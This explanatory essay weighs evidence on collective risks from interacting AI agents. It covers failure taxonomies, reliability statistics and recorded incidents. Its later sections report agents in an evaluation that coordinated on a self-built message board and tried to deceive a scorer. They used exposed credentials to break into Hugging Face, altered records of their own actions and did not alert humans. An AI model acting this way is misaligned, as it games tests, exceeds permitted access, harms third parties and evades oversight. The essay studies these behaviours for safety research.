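# What evidence would settle how dangerous interactions among AI agents are

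## The dispute and the four missing measurements

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, run in a loop by ordinary software. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. A company may use an agent to fix faults in its code, and a household may use one to book a trip. Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and researchers disagree about how much danger this adds to what each agent poses alone. Some expect it to contribute to a catastrophe, meaning very large and lasting harm to a society, while others expect small failures that engineers will fix as they fix other faults. The disagreement persists largely because nobody has good measurements of four things: how often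 interacting agents cause failures, how many agents fail together, how far a failure spreads, and how long it lasts.

Agents can interact without talking. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. The channel may be a message in plain English, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and write. A market links agents through prices, and a shared service links them through its limited capacity. Two running copies of one agent count as two agents, since each has its own context. Multi-agent dynamics are what a group does because its members affect one another.

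After consulting insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, Reid and colleagues concluded that in mid-2026 few organisations were building systems of deliberately connected agents. Coding tools are an exception, because a main agent often starts several worker agents. Agents that serve different employees also meet by accident in shared calendars, documents or code, and consumers' agents have begun to deal with companies' customer service agents.

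### How sound agents fail as a group

Suppose two hospitals buy gloves from the same supplier, and each has an AI agent place its orders. Each hospital uses 100 boxes a week. The supplier publishes last week's orders, and in a shortage it divides its stock in proportion to what each customer ordered, so a large order from one hospital would reduce the other's share. To protect its hospital's share, each agent orders 100 boxes plus one and a half times whatever the other hospital ordered above 100 the week before. A tester runs one agent against an old record in which the other hospital once ordered 110 boxes. The agent orders 115 the following week and then returns to 100, which looks prudent.

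Suppose both agents are running and hospital A needs ten extra boxes in week 1, so it orders 110. Hospital B's agent orders 115 in week 2, A's agent about 123 in week 3, and B's about 134 in week 4. The excess over the usual 100 grows by half each week, and in week 11 A's agent orders about 677 boxes, although neither hospital needs more than 100. If each agent had added only half of the other's excess, the orders would have gone 110, 105, 102.5 and so on back towards 100.

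This is a collective failure, meaning a harmful outcome that arises from the interaction of agents and that testing each agent alone would not reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real but harmless case on Amazon in 2011. Two simple pricing programs kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

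The test missed the problem because the other hospital's orders came from a fixed record, whereas in use they respond to what the agent does. The factor of one and a half is a property of one agent, and anyone who knew that both agents used it could work out the result on paper. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims that nobody can predict such dynamics from safety evaluations of single agents, which is too strong for the gloves. But a test of one agent doesn't show how its counterpart will react. A language model also has no written ordering rule to inspect, and small changes in the wording of its instructions can alter what it does.

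A group of agents can fail without any feedback loop. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, as American rules require, and another to move left, following Indian rules. In simulated road scenes, copies without this training blocked the ambulance in 2 of 40 runs, while the specialised pair blocked it in 31 of 40, even though each copy was correct by the convention it had learned. The experiment used discrete text commands and no real vehicle, so it illustrates a mechanism but provides little evidence about real traffic.

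### The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues

The driving experiment comes from a report that more than forty researchers wrote for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, in February 2025. The report sorts failures into three modes according to the agents' objectives and what people want from the agents.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it, as with the ambulance. Conflict occurs when agents' goals partly differ and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without making the others worse off. The glove orders are one example. Another is a test the report cites, in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete. After German petrol stations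 adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models acting as sellers can also come to keep prices high, even with no explicit channel for agreeing to do so.

Seven risk factors can bring these failures about, largely regardless of the agents' goals.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example in the report |
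|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows what another needs to know, and may gain by hiding it | A trading agent, trained to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | A small change in agents or their connections alters the whole network | Over eight successive AI rewrites of news articles, correct answers to factual questions fell from about 96% to under 60% |
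| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour harmful traits | Cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined over generations that inherited successful strategies |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off runaway loops | US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes in the Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
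| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | No risky case known among advanced AI agents |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents offer new means and targets of attack | An attacker could split a cyberattack into steps for several models, each safe when tested alone |

The evidence behind this scheme consists of historical events, earlier research and three new experiments: the driving test, the news rewrites, and one in which a language model tried to subvert another model that was scoring its work. Much of the history concerns simple trading and pricing programs, and the new experiments used models that are now several generations old. This evidence shows that the mechanisms exist, but not how often they cause harm in use. Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of these risks had not yet emerged. Seventeen months later, a large group of OpenAI's agents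 broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR later investigated the attack.

The report therefore recommends new kinds of evaluation. Developers should test how well models cooperate and how easily others exploit them, look for dangerous abilities that appear only in groups, and run open-ended simulations of many agents. The report also recommends studying how closely such tests match real deployments. The dispute over catastrophe depends heavily on these studies, because nobody can know how a simulation's failure rate relates to the rate in deployment until somebody compares the two.

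### The two positions

Some researchers argue that interaction among AI agents adds a substantial risk of catastrophe. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that even if every model were perfectly aligned, doing what its makers and users intend, this could not prevent failure once feedback and collective incentives dominate. Agents also act faster than people can intervene, many of them run on the same few models, and they are moving into markets, power supply and military planning. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe a scenario in which a mistake in an AI-run electricity grid blacks out a wide area and brings society to a halt. So far, these are arguments and scenarios. Darius and colleagues explore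 what could happen but do not estimate how often, and Bisconti and colleagues call their framework conceptual and leave its validation to later work.

Sceptics answer that such failures stay small, or are ordinary engineering faults under a new name. Several of their premises appear in the reports that warn of the danger. Reid and colleagues observed that where companies do chain agents together, one agent typically hands the whole task to the next and often only one is active at a time, which leaves little room for collective failures. Human organisations already use some of the remedies, such as narrow permissions, separate people to propose and approve an action, and records for auditors. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents communicate better, though they do not expect this of conflict or collusion. They also report the engineer Eric Drexler's view that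 designers can prevent collusion by restricting how agents communicate and how they are trained. A sceptic can accept the glove story and add that a pharmacist would notice the order and change one number. But the scarcity of connected agents in 2026 reflects how firms use them now, and it will stop supporting the sceptics if firms start connecting them.

### Four questions about any failure

Both camps could accept every example above and still disagree, because the examples don't provide the four missing measurements. Each measurement would answer a question about how a failure unfolds, and the hospital example illustrates each question.

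*How often does a failure start?* An odd order of 110 boxes may come once a year or every day. Counting incidents, the recorded events in which agents caused harm or crossed a limit set for them, is not enough to answer this. Ten incidents in a thousand interactions is a much higher rate than ten in a billion. To calculate the rate, we need to divide the number of incidents by the exposure, which is the amount of activity during which an incident could have happened.

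*How many agents fail together?* If 500 hospitals buy the same ordering agent, all 500 copies have the same flaw, and one piece of news about a glove shortage can trigger it everywhere on the same morning, without any agent passing anything to another. Reid and colleagues regard this copying of one flaw across a population as new, with no counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently. The quantity to measure is error correlation, which is how much more often agents fail on the same occasions, or in the same way, than independent agents would.

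*How far does the failure spread?* The supplier's agent may read the inflated orders as real demand and buy up raw material, and the manufacturer's agent may then cut off other customers. In a cascade like this, one agent's error causes errors in others, which cause more in turn. *TrinityGuard* (2026), a framework for safeguarding multi-agent systems, adds that the eventual collapse can be out of proportion to the first fault. A failure is contained if it stops after reaching a small part of the population. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half of the agents, and what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour.

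*Recovery time* is the time from the start of a failure until normal function returns, including the time people take to notice it. The hospitals' problem stops at 115 boxes if a pharmacist checks the orders every week, but reaches about 1,400 if an auditor checks them once a quarter.

A catastrophe needs bad answers to several of these questions at once. The bar is high: Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, set it at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 failures start in a year, that one in 1,000 of them reaches a large part of the agent population, and that one in 100 of those lasts long enough to pass that bar. Then

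1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.01 catastrophes a year,

or about one in a century. If agents become more alike, so that one failure in 100 reaches a large part of the population, the figure rises to one in a decade. If operators also learn to recover faster, so that only one large failure in 1,000 lasts long enough, it falls back to one in a century. A good answer to one question can in this way make up for a bad answer to another. The Flash Crash was enormous on paper, ten times the survey's financial threshold, but prices regained most of the loss the same afternoon.

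The sum has only one term for reach, but a failure can become large either by spreading from agent to agent or by arising from a flaw they all share. Barriers between agents stop the spread but do nothing about a shared flaw. Variety among agents helps against a shared flaw, but a false message that all kinds of agents believe can still pass from one to the next. So neither low error correlation nor good containment alone shows that failures stay small.

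Fast recovery makes up for a large failure only where the harm builds up over time. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators trusted the system and did not override it in the one minute they had.

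## How much a single observation can settle

Suppose a research group measuring one of these quantities connects 1,000 agents, plants an error in one of them, and finds that the error reaches more than half. This result is evidence of danger only if it is more probable if interaction among agents adds a substantial risk of catastrophe than if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. If the result has a probability of 0.6 where the danger is real and 0.2 where it isn't, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3.

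Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply with odds. A sceptic who gives the danger a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 3%. The same result moves someone at 5% to about 14%, and a proponent from 40% to about 67%. Further independent results with the same ratio would move them as follows.

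| Starting probability | After 1 result | After 2 | After 4 | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 45% | 96% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 81% | 99% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% | 98% | 99.9% |

The sceptic and the proponent start 39 percentage points apart. After one result they are 64 points apart, although they saw the same thing and agreed on what it meant. Both multiplied their odds by three, so the proponent's odds are still 66 times the sceptic's, and will remain so whatever they see, as long as they agree on the likelihood ratios. The gap in percentage points eventually closes only because no probability can exceed 100%.

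Seven positive results in a row is also too optimistic an assumption. The test has a 40% chance of coming up blank if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, so a blank result halves everyone's odds that the danger is real. If it is real, about 12 of 20 tests should come out positive and 8 blank, which would leave the sceptic about 95% sure of the danger. The tests must also be independent, meaning that one outcome doesn't make another more likely once we assume the danger is real, or once we assume it is absent. Twenty papers that test the same model in the same simulator are closer to one test than to twenty independent ones.

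People may also disagree about the ratio. A sceptic might hold that errors spread through simulated agents 60% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because simulations leave out the staff and filters that stop errors in a company. For this sceptic the ratio is 1, so no number of such results would change their estimate of the danger. Before a test, surveys can ask people how likely they think a result is if the danger is real and how likely if it isn't, which would at least show where they disagree.

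### What an absence of disasters shows

AI agents have caused no catastrophe so far, and sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence for their view. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times a catastrophe could have happened.

Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of failure. The probability of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this equal to 5%:

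(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If nobody has died in 100 operations, the death rate could still be 3%. The bound is usually labelled "95% confidence", meaning that a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, since that probability also depends on what we believed beforehand.

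Suppose AI agents have run for a million agent-days (an agent-day is one agent running for one day) without a failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million agent-days. If ten million agents are in use, that still allows up to 30 failures a day.

The bound is an upper limit and a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when they go into further calculations. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining these bounds compounds the pessimism. Using rule-of-three bounds for all three terms of the earlier sum for catastrophes would give a figure that is right only if all three rates are as bad as the records allow.

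In another respect the rule is too optimistic, because it treats every trial as independent. Suppose the million agent-days came from 10,000 copies of one model running for 100 days, and the copies share a flaw that only a certain kind of news can trigger. If no such news arrived, the extra copies provided no more evidence about this flaw. There were only 100 trials of it, one for each day, so the rule still allows a 3% chance each day that all 10,000 copies fail together.

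In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed that if test results are as strongly correlated as possible, a system that fails more than once in 10,000 uses may still have a nearly 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. They also considered a cautious assessor who thinks positive correlation is only 5% likely. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like a sign that the tests were too easy or that whatever checks the results is missing failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that in some scenarios a spotless record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. These are worst cases by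 design, and they don't apply if the assessor can rule out correlation, but correlation is an obvious thing to expect among copies of one model.

Agent-days may be the wrong unit, because the danger may lie in the whole connected system of agents, and there is only one such system to observe. If catastrophes occur at a rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3. One year without a catastrophe therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. Ruling out rates above one a century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the system would have to stay unchanged throughout.

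One year without a catastrophe shouldn't move a proponent far either. Someone who expects a catastrophe every ten years gives such a year a probability of about 90%, while a sceptic gives it nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.9, which lowers a proponent's confidence in the danger from 40% to about 38%. Each year up to 2026 should lower it even less, because few organisations were connecting their agents and the danger was barely tested.

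The unit of observation can be larger than one agent but smaller than the whole world. If a failure starts and ends inside one company's group of agents, each such group is a separate trial, and observing a few thousand companies could give a useful bound on the failure's probability within a year. That bound wouldn't cover failures that happen only when many companies' agents are connected.

### The limits of reliability testing

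Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. For critical equipment in civil aircraft, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that no feasible test could show that complex software meets such a target. Suppose a program fails at an unknown constant rate, it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the tester had no prior opinion about the rate. The probability that it runs for a further *t* hours without failing is then

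*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run without failing in a test of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

This arithmetic is less limiting for AI agents, because a company can run many copies at once. A million agents accumulate a billion agent-hours in six weeks. That helps reveal faults that show up in one agent at a time, provided the copies meet varied enough situations, but the connected system has still been observed for only six weeks.

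Sceptics expect engineers to fix failures as they appear, and Littlewood and Strigini also examined the limits of this approach. In data from a military-style command and control program, the mean time between failures grew as engineers removed faults, but each improvement took longer than the last. After 40 failures, the program had run for 22 times the mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures, for 70 times. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Some fixes also introduce new faults. So the sceptics are probably right about common failures, but a catastrophe would more likely come from the rare faults that remain.

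The builders' good record gives only limited assurance about their next system. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, so the next system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

Testers don't have to start from ignorance, because engineers' knowledge of how a system works can count for as much as testing. A simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula treats this prior knowledge as a number of hours without failure and adds it to the hours of testing. But to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, the tester must already have knowledge worth 999,000 hours.

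*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) made this reply precise for driverless cars. It uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can justify. For example, after checking a simple backup system that stops the car, an assessor might be 90% sure that the car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with this one statement, and the method uses the set that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test.

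American drivers caused about one death per 92 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. Being 95% confident means having odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1 and needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2 from the test, while the second starts at 1 to 9 and needs a ratio of 171. No amount of driving without a death lets either of them conclude that the car is better than the hundredfold goal, because neither has any beliefs about rates below it.

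Updates use up this advantage quickly. Suppose the first assessor's car has driven its 69 million miles and the maker releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. Developers of AI agents replace their models every few months, and each replacement may also change how the agents react to one another.

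The conservative method can also require far more testing than the ordinary one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered claims such as a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. An assessor who begins by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 tasks without a failure. If the assessor drops the unjustified beliefs in that starting point, commits only to how probable three broad ranges are, and assumes the worst within each, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000.

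Appealing to prior knowledge is therefore a good reply when somebody can inspect the part that provides the safety. In the glove example, a limit of 200 boxes on any order would be a line of ordinary code, and a reader could check that it works whatever the language model does. The reply is much weaker for a population of agents from many companies. Nobody designed the whole population, so there is no design to inspect, and beliefs about how it behaves must come from simulations or from other kinds of system.

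In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still thought the message of their first paper, published two decades earlier, was valid. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main obstacle then became doubt about whether the simulator and its checks were right. The same doubt applies with some force to simulated populations of agents, which are easy to run but hard to compare with real ones.

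Their argument is about what a tester can know, and a system may be extremely reliable even if no one can show it. Sceptics therefore have no reason to raise their probability of catastrophe, though they can't use testing to prove safety. Their first paper also describes a way to avoid needing such a proof. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, assessors were never to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Companies could likewise limit what agents control so that a failure of all of them would be tolerable.

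### Whether small failures predict large ones

Small failures are common enough to count, and a researcher might try to estimate the risk of catastrophes from them. The estimate depends on how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger. In a thin-tailed distribution, very large failures are rare enough to ignore, but in a heavy-tailed one they are rare but still possible, and a few may cause most of the total harm. The two distributions can look the same for a long time. For example, Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

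Suppose a register records how many agents each incident affected. Up to 50 agents, the number of incidents halves with every ten agents added. Beyond 50 there are two possibilities. In the thin-tailed case the halving continues as before. In the heavy-tailed case the incidents follow a power law, under which doubling the size divides the number of incidents by the same factor at every size, here about 2.5. Out of 10,000 incidents we would then expect these numbers:

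| Incidents affecting more than | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 agents | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 50 agents | 313 | 313 |
| 100 agents | 10 | 127 |
| 1,000 agents | effectively 0 | 6 |
| 10,000 agents | effectively 0 | 0.3 |

About 97% of the incidents are the same in both cases, so counting them, however carefully, would not show which case holds. The largest incidents are the ones that distinguish the two cases. In a register of 100 incidents, the probability that at least one affected more than 100 agents is 72% with the heavy tail and 9% with the thin one. Seeing such an incident therefore favours the heavy tail by a likelihood ratio of nearly 8, and seeing none gives a ratio of about 0.3. *Instability and Information* (2015) compares a similar pair, a bell curve and a distribution that matches it up to a threshold and then follows a power law.

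The factor of 2.5 comes from power cuts. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, studied six years of records from an electricity company in the north-eastern United States, including 558 events that each involved ten or more line outages. Events ten times as large were about 20 times as rare. Among events caused mainly by weather, those ten times as large were only about three times as rare, although this estimate rests on 29 events. Among events with main causes other than weather and trees, they were more than 300 times as rare. Ahmad and Dobson calculated that they needed about 200 large events to measure their index of resilience to within about 10%. They also consider extrapolation beyond the largest blackout on record very uncertain, though better than ignoring larger ones.

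Extrapolation can still be useful. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest, and fitted curves to the rest. From these curves they estimated an 11% to 35% probability of at least one attack of that size over the period. Data on the smaller attacks thus showed that a very large one was possible. But even with thousands of events, statistical tests couldn't distinguish a power law from two other curves, and the highest estimate was about three times the lowest.

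Nobody has shown that failures among AI agents have a heavy tail, as many other disasters do. The estimates in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) imply that, for most wars and natural disasters, an event with ten times as many deaths is only three to six times as rare. Whether agent failures follow this pattern depends on how they arise. If each affected agent passes its error to fewer than one other on average, very large cascades should be extremely rare. A flaw shared by every copy of a model could produce large failures but few of intermediate size, which would fit neither pattern.

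Small incidents may also follow a different curve from large ones. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found that a simple power law was enough to describe identity thefts only above a size of about 70,000, and that smaller thefts needed another formula. Researchers often look for a power law by checking whether the data form a straight line on logarithmic axes, but *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* warns that a small sample from a thin-tailed distribution can also look roughly straight.

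To tell the two cases apart, a register would need to be most complete for large incidents and to record each one's size and cause. A simple check is to calculate what share of the incidents that reached a given size went on to reach twice that size. In the thin-tailed example, 3% of the incidents that affect 50 agents go on to affect 100, and only 0.1% of those that affect 100 go on to affect 200. In the heavy-tailed example, the share is 41% both times. The register should also record why each incident stopped. If a person switched the agents off after 60 were affected, the incident's size depends on how quickly that person reacted, and we can't tell from it how far the failure would have spread.

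## Recorded incidents in which AI agents interacted

In July 2026, agents in an internal evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier that year, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave in a laboratory experiment, and a social network for agents called Moltbook opened to the public. None of these cases involves agents doing routine work for businesses and their customers, where a failure rate would be most useful.

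An incident can involve many agents without being a collective failure. The test is what would have happened if each agent had received the same task, tools and messages from people, but had no contact with other agents. If the harm would not have occurred, interaction was necessary to it. If the harm would have been smaller, interaction enlarged it, and if nothing would have changed, interaction did not contribute. A firm answer would require a comparison run in which the agents could not reach one another. None of these cases had one, so any verdict is a judgement about what would have happened.

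### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working in OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They could read the reasoning that the models write before acting. Here, "an agent believed something" means that the agent treated it as true in its written reasoning.

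On 7 and 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw can't be used to break into the program. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software through one shared service. Agents with impossible tasks noticed the others' activity there, and on the evening of 8 July one of them left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, using the service as a message board.

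Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They did not submit it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flag, and their several days of collective effort were based on a mistake. A lone agent could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the paper, but agents on the board also passed that conclusion to newcomers as settled fact.

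The attack grew out of attempts to deceive this imagined scorer. On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a related benchmark, and it asked whether anyone had a login. The next morning another agent took up the request and found working credentials exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. A third agent reproduced and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon one of them became able to run its own programs on Hugging Face's servers, and by the next morning the agents had reached private database records and code.

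About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it. Their decisions were not independent, since the agents had all read the same board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were also copies of a single unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

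### Division of labour, sacrifice and refusal

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, which let it run for longer. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this one. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, other agents took over the coordination and sent their peers into separate "lanes".

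The agents also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. These rules worked unevenly. When a file that one agent owned went missing and the owner didn't respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then put a backup in place. A different agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a higher-stakes plan before going ahead.

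Some of the group's research required an agent to risk its own task. For example, an agent might disable the program it was supposed to break into, to find out whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets were nearly used up and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a test and never reported back, and within minutes the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

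In their reasoning, some agents described this help as altruistic, but many of them had little to lose by helping. An agent that had already seen its computed flag believed that the scorer would fail it whatever it did, and recruiters used this as an argument. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew its version shortly before submitting, because it judged the danger to its task too great. There is therefore good evidence that agents cooperate when they think they have little to lose, but weaker evidence that they do so when they have a lot to lose. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behaviour, but the investigators didn't look into it.

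Most agents that joined the attack also had reasons of their own. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check this classification closely. If it is roughly right, the board mattered more for showing an opportunity to agents with the same aim than for relaying orders.

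Refusal was rare. One agent read about the attack, concluded that it was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but, as far as the investigators know, avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent seems to have obeyed. More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

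### What the investigation could establish

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that sometimes took the investigators a while to catch, and they often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They also couldn't rule out that the agents doing the analysis had deliberately misled them.

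OpenAI set the period for the investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the continued break-in at OpenAI itself after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also say that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again influenced some judgement calls during drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

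The evidence is fairly complete. The first set of about 285 transcripts held only around 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI later supplied a much larger one. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages in the larger set to the exact action that produced each one. Agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only alterations that were small tests, but they may have missed subtler ones.

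Interaction was necessary to an attack of this size, and probably to this attack, though a single agent might have carried out a smaller break-in. The investigators conclude that the board played a critical role, and that on several projects the group achieved things that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, but it was answering another agent's request, and a different agent achieved the deeper access. The reasoning about "peers" also suggests that some agents would have stopped if they had been alone. However, each agent was already willing to cheat on an impossible task, which a test of one agent could have revealed, unlike the agents ordering gloves, which were sound individually and failed only as a group.

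If none of the many thousands of agents that never found the board attacked Hugging Face, the case that the board was necessary for the attack would be much stronger. The investigators' main set of transcripts can't show whether this is true because it contained only agents that had used the board.

The two camps can also disagree about how far the case generalises. The task was hacking, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block it, many of the tasks were impossible, and some agents could run for days. Few offices would reproduce these conditions. However, OpenAI had good reason to keep its agents apart, and they still built a shared message board three times. They built the first in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July when it replaced the shared service. They had built a second by the afternoon of 8 July, and a few hours later an agent that didn't know about it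 started the main board.

### Six agents in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged experiment in which twenty AI researchers tried, over two weeks, to deceive, overload or take over six AI agents. The agents were set up with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, a memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual computer and email account and could rewrite its own instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and shared one chat server. The other two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

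The paper describes eleven failures or notable behaviours and five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. It was meant to show that certain weaknesses exist, for which a single example is enough. It doesn't estimate how often agents fail, and the researchers did not write up every unsuccessful attempt.

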